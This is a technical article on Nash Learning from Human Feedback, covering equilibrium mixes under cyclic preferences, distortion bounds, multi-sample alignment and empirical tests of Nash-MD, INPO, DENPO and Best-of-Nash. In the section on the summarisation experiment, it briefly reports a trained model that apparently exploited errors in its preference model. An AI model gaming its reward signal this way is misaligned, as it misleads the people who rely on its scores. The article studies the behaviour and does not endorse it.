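Liu and colleagues say that NLHF preserves minority preferences when there is no Condorcet winner, which they consider most important for prompts that ask for opinions rather than facts. By "preserve" they mean that at least two answers keep a positive probability. This does not guarantee any particular answer a minimum probability, or tie an answer's probability to how many people want it.

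### Group sizes and equilibrium probabilities

In the 45/30/25 population, the equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. The 25% group's favourite, C, therefore appears four times as often as B, the favourite of the larger 30% group.

| Answer | Share who rank it first | Second | Last | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 25% | 10% |
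| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 40% |

The equilibrium probabilities follow from the second choices. Each answer's probability is one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. To see why, recall that A's probability is proportional to B's margin over C. Everyone prefers B to C except the 25% who rank C over A over B, and they are also the only people who rank A second. So B's margin over C is one half minus the share who rank A second. The other two margins work the same way, and because the three groups add up to one, the three margins add up to one half. Dividing each margin by one half gives

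p(A) = 1 − 2 × (share who rank A second)

and likewise for B and C. The formula holds for any population made up of these three rankings in which every group is smaller than one half.

The mix has some odd consequences. Suppose one person in a hundred switches from ranking C over A over B to ranking B over C over A. B gains supporters but stays at 10%, because the same 45% of people still rank it second. A rises from 50% to 52%, even though the people who switched moved it from second place to last.

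The policy's probabilities are chosen to keep any rival from winning a majority against it. Against a rival that always gives B, the policy gains when it gives A and loses when it gives C. The more people prefer B to C, the more often the policy has to give A to make up the loss. The number of people who like A best affects A's probability only indirectly. When the three groups are equally large, the formula gives each answer a probability of one third, so examples with balanced cycles make the equilibrium look more proportional to group size than it usually is.

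The next table shows how each group fares.

| Group | Gets its favourite | Gets its second choice | Gets its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C (45%) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| B over C over A (30%) | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| C over A over B (25%) | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The smallest group is the least likely to get its last choice. If 1,000 people ask the question, the mix gives about 355 their favourite answer and another 355 their last choice. A policy that gave the answers in proportion to first choices would also give about 355 people their favourite, but only about 320 their last choice. Always giving A would do better on both counts, with 450 people getting their favourite and 300 their last choice. The 30% group gains from the mix, because it would get its last choice every time if the policy always gave A.

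A mixed policy can also give nearly all its probability to one answer. In the misreporting example from Kim and colleagues, three groups of almost equal size favour different answers, and one group's false reports raise its favourite to 94% and leave the other two answers with 3% each. If those same reports were sincere, the equilibrium would be the same, and about two thirds of people would almost never get their favourite.

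### A minority of 49%

If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. In the cycle, by contrast, a group of 25% gets its favourite 40% of the time, because that answer beats A and so the equilibrium has to include it. An answer that loses every contest is left out, however large the group that prefers it.

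Because a mix needs at least three answers when there are no ties, it offers nothing to the losing side of a yes-or-no question.

A KL penalty would keep B in use, but how often the policy gives B would depend mainly on how often the reference model does. With τ = 0.1, the policy gives B 47.5% of the time if the reference model gives both answers equally often, and about 4.5% of the time if the reference model gives B 5% of the time.

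Supporters of NLHF can reply that always giving A is correct, because a majority prefers it to any policy that sometimes gives B. This is a coherent defence of majority rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that NLHF preserves minority preferences, since here it drops the minority's answer.

### How well people do on average

A stronger argument for NLHF is that it protects people's average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* supposes that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer, and that someone comparing x with y picks x with probability

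1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

The Bradley–Terry model here describes one person's choices. The parameter β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is about 4.6. Because people have different utilities, their pooled choices may not fit any single Bradley–Terry model.

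A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility. When developers limit how far the policy may move from the reference model, the method is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

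The proof for NLHF is short. With β = 4.6, if a person values one answer more than another by an amount d, the chance of picking the better answer exceeds one half by at least 0.49 × d and at most 1.15 × d. It follows that, averaged over the population,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ 1.15 × (average utility of x) − 0.49 × (average utility of y)

The same inequality holds when x and y come from two policies. The equilibrium policy scores at least one half against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If we put the equilibrium policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y, the left side is at least zero. So the best policy's average utility is at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34, times that of the equilibrium. For any β, the bound is

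(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

No method can guarantee more if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority has only a slight preference against it, so every contest is a tie. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others 0.08, but nothing in the data shows which answer is special. With many answers, any method will usually miss it. The ratio between these averages rises to the bound as the majority's utilities shrink further and the minority shrinks to match. If people supply several comparisons each, the same limit applies to any method that picks an answer that loses every contest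 no more often than random choice would pick it. Both NLHF and RLHF without a penalty meet this condition.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis, and their bounds are worse.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |

These are approximations for large β. If developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

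The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. Suppose again that β = 4.6, and that 5% of people value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The other 95% value c at 1, a at about 0.2 and b at 0. In the recorded choices, b beats c 5.9% of the time and a beats c 5.0% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model therefore scores b above a, although a has about four times the average utility. This does no harm if the policy can give c, which scores higher than both. But if the reference model almost never gives c and the policy has to stay close to it, the choice is between a and b, and RLHF favours b. NLHF uses the direct comparison between a and b, in which about 70% of choices favour a.

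NLHF's guarantee depends on people making noisy choices. People who care little choose almost at random and largely cancel each other out, which gives more influence to those who care a lot. If 49% of people value B at 1 and A at 0, and the other 51% value A at 0.1 and B at 0, then with β = 4.6, B wins 68% of the choices and NLHF outputs B. If β is 10, choices reveal less about how much people care, and the bound rises from 2.34 to 5. If people always picked the answer they liked better, however slight the difference, there would be no finite bound.

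The guarantee is also about the worst-case population, so RLHF may do better in a particular one. In the 45/30/25 population, suppose people value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last choice at 0. Always giving A yields an average value of 0.575. The 50/10/40 mix yields 0.5, the same as picking one of the three answers uniformly at random.

A model can achieve the highest average utility without ever giving the minority the answer it prefers. In the 51/49 population, suppose each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Always giving A achieves the maximum average of 0.51 but leaves 49% of people with 0. A 51/49 mix of answers would lower the average to just over 0.50. *Distortion of AI Alignment* calls high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for a diverse population and leaves fairness for future work.

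### Choosing among several sampled answers

So far, each person has seen one answer. A model could instead produce k answers and let the user pick. This would seem to favour a policy that gives varied answers. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) ask how often a random person would find at least one of the k answers as good as the single answer from a rival policy. An answer identical to the rival's counts as equally good.

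For every k, some policy provably achieves a rate of at least k/(k + 1) against every rival when the model draws k independent answers from it. Two answers are enough for 67% and nine for 90%. No method can guarantee more in general. Choosing at random among all possible answers also approaches 100% as k grows, but may need about as many samples as there are possible answers.

To reach this rate, a policy must also give some chance to the favourite answer of any large enough minority. If it never gives a group's favourite answer, a rival that always does would beat every sampled answer for that group. The policy can therefore reach k/(k + 1) only if the group's share is at most 1/(k + 1). With three samples, for instance, any answer that more than 25% of people rank first must have some chance of appearing.

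The NLHF policy doesn't meet this condition. In the 51/49 population it always gives A, so ten samples are ten copies of A, and the 49% are no better off than with one. Cai and Zheng use near-even splits like this one to prove that extra samples from the NLHF policy cannot guarantee a rate noticeably above one half.

NLHF does better on the 45/30/25 population because its policy there is mixed. The table gives the rate against the strongest rival in each case, and the rate for the policy Cai and Zheng propose.

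| Samples k | k/(k + 1) | 51/49: NLHF | 51/49: Cai and Zheng's policy | 45/30/25: NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 51% | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 51% | 93.8% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 51% | 98.4% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 51% | 99.95% | 89.5% |

In the 51/49 population, Cai and Zheng's policy reaches 75% even with one sample. It gives A and B almost equally often, so its answer often matches the rival's, and matching answers count as equally good.

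In the 45/30/25 population, the 50/10/40 mix just exceeds k/(k + 1) with two or three samples. With more samples, it falls below that because it gives B so rarely. Even with ten samples, the 30% group has a 35% chance of not seeing B, its favourite.

Cai and Zheng instead propose a game in which k + 1 players each submit one answer. A player's payoff is the chance that a random person strictly prefers that player's answer to all the others. Unlike the average win rate in MNPO, this payoff rewards a player for satisfying people whom the other answers leave out.

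The proof uses an equilibrium in which all players have the same policy. If we draw k + 1 answers from one policy, each is a person's strict favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1), by symmetry. No player can gain by switching policies at the equilibrium, so an answer from a rival policy beats all k equilibrium answers with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The best of the k answers is therefore at least as good as the rival's with probability at least k/(k + 1).

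For two answers, the equilibrium is easy to calculate. Suppose shares a and b of the population prefer A and B. A player who gives A gains only if all the other players give B, and the reverse holds for a player who gives B. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

p(A)/p(B) = (a/b)^(1/k)

For the 51/49 population and two samples, the policy gives A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%, which is close to proportional only because the groups are nearly equal. If 90% of people prefer A and the policy is designed for nine samples, it gives A about 56% of the time and B 44%. A user who reads all nine answers will almost certainly find a suitable one, but a user who reads only the first will often get B, which 90% of people like less.

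The general guarantee becomes similarly weak with fewer samples. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy that achieves k/(k + 1) with k samples achieves at least ℓ/(k + 1) with ℓ samples, where ℓ is less than k. For a policy built for nine samples, this guarantees only 10% with a single answer, compared with 50% for NLHF. A developer therefore needs to know in advance how many answers users will read.

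The results also assume that someone picks the best answer correctly. Cai and Zheng suggest a second model could predict the user's choice, but acknowledge that it would make mistakes. They have not yet tested the method on language models. For games with more than two players, there is no general proof that self-play converges to an equilibrium, although a policy drawn at random from the training history approaches the guaranteed rate. Cai and Zheng also describe a two-player version, in which one player submits k answers and the other submits a different number. They adapt COMAL to train a single model for this version, and in theory its latest policy converges.

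### One answer that states several views

Sampling gives different users different answers, but it does not match users to the answers they want. In the 45/30/25 population, the NLHF policy gives members of the 45% group their last choice, C, 40% of the time. A model with access to each user's ranking could give everyone their favourite.

Kim and colleagues credit Sorensen and colleagues with separating three aims that "pluralism" can refer to. A model can match the distribution of views in the population, adapt to a particular user's views, or present the range of reasonable views in its response. A mixed policy can at best achieve the first. Each response may still be one-sided, and a reader who asks once cannot tell that other people got different ones.

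The preference game treats a response that sets out several views as another answer. Suppose we add such an answer, D, to the 45/30/25 population, and everyone ranks it directly below their favourite. D then beats A by 55 to 45, B by 70 to 30 and C by 75 to 25. It is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium gives only D. The policy no longer preserves minority preferences by Liu and colleagues' definition, although every reader now sees all three views.

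In the 51/49 population, a balanced answer that everyone ranks second loses to A by 49 to 51. If two people in a hundred switched from A to the balanced answer, it would beat A by 51 to 49, and NLHF would always give it. So whether NLHF presents both sides of a question can depend on a few people in the majority who prefer a balanced answer to one that only supports their own view.

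## Whether trained models keep several answers

The theory predicts that, for the 45/30/25 population, a model trained to the equilibrium with a very weak KL penalty will give A about 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. An experiment could check this, but most published experiments instead measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to other answers. Whether the training preferences contained any disagreement to preserve depends first on who supplied them.

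| Method | Source of the training preferences | Could they contain a cycle? | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (2024) | Preference model fitted to people's choices | Yes | PaLM 2 Large |
| INPO (2025), main version | Preference model | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |
| INPO (2025), second version | Reward model | No | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DENPO (2026) | Reward model | No | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini |
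| Best-of-Nash (2026) | Preference model | Yes | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

The main results of all these studies are win rates and similar scores from a judge, not measures of variety. Their main experiments use models with at most eight billion parameters, and none documents a deployed assistant trained towards the equilibrium.

### The first experiment, on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising texts. They fitted a preference model and a reward model, each with about three billion parameters, to 92,820 human choices between two summaries. On test examples, the preference model agreed with people at best 78% of the time and the reward model 76%. They then trained smaller models to write summaries. For every pair of these models, PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries. The sampling error on each win rate is at most 2.3 percentage points.

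The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, while a model trained by plain self-play beat it 48.9% of the time. Another model, trained only against the original model, beat the RLHF model only 14.8% of the time. It beat the original model 94.3% of the time, less often than any other trained model did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors on the original model's summaries.

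The choice of judge also matters. The self-play model scores 74.1% against RLHF, instead of 48.9%, when the judge is the preference model used in training and the payoff includes the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as showing that NLHF can work in practice. They don't claim that it outperforms RLHF, partly because the two approaches used different fitted models.

People supplied the original choices, so the preference model could have learned real disagreements. But the published win rates compare whole models, so they are weak evidence about cycles among the answers to a prompt. The best Nash-MD model beat all 13 other models, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Three of the others form a cycle, but each beats the next only about 51% of the time, a margin well within the sampling error.

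### INPO with a preference model and with a reward model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, trained a model based on LLaMA-3-8B for three rounds, with new prompts in each. They replaced human labellers with either a fitted preference model or a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model. The study is useful here because only the preference model can produce cycles.

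The main evaluation used three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares each answer with one by an earlier version of GPT-4.

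| Training method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Repeated DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Most of INPO's improvement did not depend on cyclic preferences. With the reward model, which cannot represent cycles, INPO gained 21.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, about four fifths of its gain with the preference model.

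Zhang and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption matters. But the preference model may simply be more accurate, as it was in earlier tests they cite. The Arena-Hard results favour this explanation. Switching to the preference model raised DPO's score by 5.4 points and INPO's by only 3.1, even though DPO still assumes one score per answer and cannot learn a cycle of preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, DPO gained only 0.2 points and INPO gained 5.0, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

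### How the choice of training pairs can hide a cycle

INPO's convergence proof requires the two answers in each comparison to come directly from the current model. In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead generated eight answers to each prompt and used the best and the worst. When they used the preference model, they found these two through a knockout tournament, in which winners were compared with winners and losers with losers until one of each remained. They then compared the overall winner with the overall loser and discarded the pair if the overall winner lost.

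If there are no cycles or ties, the overall winner is the best answer and always beats the overall loser. The pair can therefore fail the final check only if the comparisons contain a cycle or a tie. Suppose a smaller tournament has four answers, A, B, C and a second A, and the judge follows the majorities in the 45/30/25 population:

1. A beats B, and C beats the other A.
2. Among the winners, C beats A. Among the losers, B loses to A.
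3. The overall winner is C and the overall loser is B, but B beats C, so the pair is discarded.

Other draws would keep some of the cycle's pairs, so the filter doesn't remove the cycle entirely. But the filter changes which pairs the model learns from, so the result may no longer be the equilibrium of the original game.

A judge that always follows the majority causes a further problem, because its verdicts don't show how large each majority is. For the 45/30/25 population, the equilibrium would become one third for each answer, as under Kreweras's rule.

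### When the judge has only one score per answer

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, the practical version of their exploration method, in June 2026. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and ran each setting three times. The Skywork reward model supplied all the training preferences. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

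| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| INPO, eight times the step size | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% ± 0.8 | 50.7% ± 2.1 |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

INPO and DENPO differ most clearly in stability. With the largest steps, INPO ended with a lower score than the model it started from, while DENPO achieved its best scores. At the default step size, their scores differed little. The runs with larger steps also used a weaker KL penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of step size.

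These results cannot show whether DENPO preserves disagreement, because the reward model contained none. Suppose we fit a reward model to the 45/30/25 population and use it as the judge in NLHF. The fitted model ranks A first, so the equilibrium without a penalty gives only A. Fitting the reward model erases the majority for C over A before NLHF begins, and no training algorithm can recover it from this judge.

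Training against several opponents, as in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, would not help a model keep several answers if the judge is a Bradley–Terry reward model. The answer with the highest score would have the highest win rate against every opponent, and therefore the highest average win rate. Multiplayer training may still be more stable, but a better benchmark score would not show that it had kept minority answers.

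### How often Best-of-Nash had a single best answer

Hosseini and colleagues tested their inference-time methods in September 2026. An eight-billion-parameter model generated 64 answers to each of 300 prompts, 100 from each of three datasets. Best-of-Nash used a preference model's predictions to sample one of the 64 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared that answer with a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie, worth half a win.

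They also tested the Borda rule on the same predictions.

| Dataset | Original model | Borda rule | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Best-of-Nash did only one to three points better than the Borda rule. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can reach five points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

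Hosseini and colleagues then examined why the two methods were so close. In 73.8% of the 64-answer samples, the answer with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner, so both methods returned the same answer. The equilibrium can have been mixed in at most the other 26.2%, and the true figure may be lower because some of those samples may have had a Condorcet winner that the Borda rule did not select.

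This is rare direct evidence about the preferences that NLHF methods work with. It is also relevant to INPO, because both studies took their preference models from the same earlier project. But the figure comes from one fitted model's predictions, and errors in those predictions can create or hide cycles. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the agreement comes from the data and does not make the equilibrium calculation redundant. Their argument is fair for samples without a Condorcet winner, but a test of NLHF's benefits would have to report those samples separately.

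They also ran a more careful comparison than the INPO experiment, training a reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same human choices. They then used each to select from 128 answers. The reward model's selections won 64.0% of the time and the preference model's, made with Best-of-Nash, won 68.0%, compared with 47.0% for random selection. Differences in training data can't explain the gap because both models used the same data, but the preference model could still have done better by predicting ordinary, non-cyclic choices more accurately.

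In a further test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning with Nash-MD raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, and Best-of-Nash raised it to 50.5% without fine-tuning. Best-of-Nash explicitly calculates the probabilities for each prompt, so it would be easy to count how many of the 64 answers have a positive probability, but the study's tables report win rates instead.

### Why a win rate does not measure variety

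A high win rate doesn't show that a model gives several answers, and a model that always gives the same answer can have a higher win rate than the equilibrium. Suppose a benchmark uses B as its reference answer and the judge's preferences match those of the 45/30/25 population. A model that always gives A wins 70% of the time, while the exact equilibrium wins 50% because it draws with every answer in the cycle.

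A benchmark with a fixed reference answer rewards the best response to that answer, and some single answer is always a best response. The equilibrium instead protects against the strongest rival. If the reference answer loses to A, B and C by wide margins, both models will score well, and the benchmark won't distinguish them.

Zhou and colleagues compared their trained models directly with one another, using what they call the ground-truth preference. This avoids a mismatch between the preferences used for training and evaluation, but a model that beats a few others may still lose to one that wasn't tested.

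Cai and colleagues call a small duality gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". A small gap means that no rival wins by much, but it does not show that the policy gives several answers. In the near-indifferent population with majorities of 52%, 52.5% and 50.5%, a policy that always gives A loses to C by only 50.5% to 49.5%. Its duality gap is one percentage point, although the exact equilibrium gives A half the time. An evaluation therefore needs to measure how often the policy gives each answer as well as the gap.

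### Variety that does not come from cycles

A trained model may also give several answers for reasons unrelated to cycles. To see how large the effect of these other causes can be, we can compare the 45/30/25 population with a nearly identical one that has a Condorcet winner. Suppose ten people in every hundred switch from ranking C over A over B to A over C over B. A then beats C by 55% to 45%, while the other two majorities stay at 70% and 75%.

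The next table gives calculated policies for both populations, starting from a reference model that gives the three answers equally often. The self-play row uses a step size of η = 4. The columns headed "Differ" give the chance that two answers drawn from the policy are different.

| Training | Cycle: A / B / C | Differ | Condorcet winner: A / B / C | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of self-play, no penalty | 60 / 25 / 15 | 56% | 72 / 19 / 9 | 44% |
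| Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | 51 / 24 / 25 | 62% | 63 / 18 / 19 | 53% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.01 | 52 / 11 / 37 | 58% | 99 / 0 / 1 | 1% |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 50 / 10 / 40 | 58% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0% |

After three rounds, or with τ = 0.1, both policies give varied answers. For the second population, this variety is left over from the reference model, though a researcher who saw only those results might conclude that NLHF had preserved a disagreement. The policies for the two populations differ clearly only when the penalty is weak and training has run long enough.

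The INPO and DENPO experiments both stopped after three rounds. When Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from INPO with the preference model, its score fell from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 37.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard. If they had also measured the variety of answers in this comparison, they could have estimated how much of it came from the penalty. They would still have needed longer training to rule out the effect of stopping early.

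Sampling settings can also add or remove variety. A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and the "temperature" controls how strongly it favours the more likely fragments. If each answer is a single fragment and the model gives two answers with probabilities of 98% and 2%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 87.5% and 12.5%. A temperature near zero removes nearly all variety, so a model that had learned the 50/10/40 equilibrium exactly would almost always give A.

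Milder settings can matter too. During training, Nan and colleagues generated answers with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p cut-off of 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of most likely fragments whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. For single-fragment answers at the 50/10/40 equilibrium, this temperature changes the probabilities to about 55%, 5% and 40%. A and C then total more than 90%, so the cut-off removes B. The remaining mix of A and C loses to a policy that always gives C, by about 53 to 47. With longer answers, the settings act on each fragment separately, so their effect on whole answers is harder to predict.

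### An experiment that would isolate the effect of cycles

The main experiments with Nash-MD, INPO, DENPO and Best-of-Nash do not compare a trained language model's probabilities with the exact equilibrium of a known cycle. Munos and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for their worked example of three types of people, described earlier. Synthetic games, such as the one Tiapkin and colleagues used, allow an exact comparison because the researcher chooses the payoffs. A similar test with a language model could use prompts with three short answers and a simulated population with known rankings, much like Kim and colleagues' test with colours.

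For each comparison, the researcher would draw one simulated person at random and record that person's choice. The recorded choices would then reflect the size of each majority, which would be lost if a judge always followed the majority. Training would use every pair the model generates, without selecting the best and worst answers.

The researcher would train one copy of the model on the 45/30/25 population and another on the matched population in which A is a Condorcet winner. Both copies would start from the same reference model and be trained with the same settings. Because language models usually assign higher probability to some words than others, the researcher would also repeat the training with the labels A, B and C assigned to different texts.

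Training both copies several times, with a weaker penalty each time, would then show whether the variety comes from the penalty or the cycle. Each run should continue until the probabilities stop changing or the researcher can show that they are circling. If the variety comes from the penalty, it should fade in both copies as the penalty weakens. If it comes from the cycle, the first copy should approach 50/10/40 while the second approaches A alone.

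To measure the result, the researcher would read the three probabilities directly from the model at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off, and add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. The researcher would also use the known rankings to calculate the strongest rival's exact win rate against the policy, because a policy that looks varied but loses heavily to one answer has not reached the equilibrium.

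A further change to the population would test whether the model has learned the equilibrium mix or just gives varied answers. Suppose 10% of people switch from ranking A over B over C to A over C over B. The share who rank each answer first stays the same, but the majority for B over C falls from 75% to 65%. The equilibrium percentages for A, B and C change from 50/10/40 to 37.5/12.5/50. A model that only keeps its reference model's variety, or that answers in proportion to first choices, would not make this change.

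The same design could then use real people. Many people would rank the same few answers to each prompt, and the researcher would train the model on some people's choices and use the others' to check that the cycles were real. Prompts with a Condorcet winner would serve as the control. If the trained model preserves disagreement as the theory predicts, its answers should vary on the prompts with confirmed cycles and become much less varied on the control prompts as the penalty weakens.
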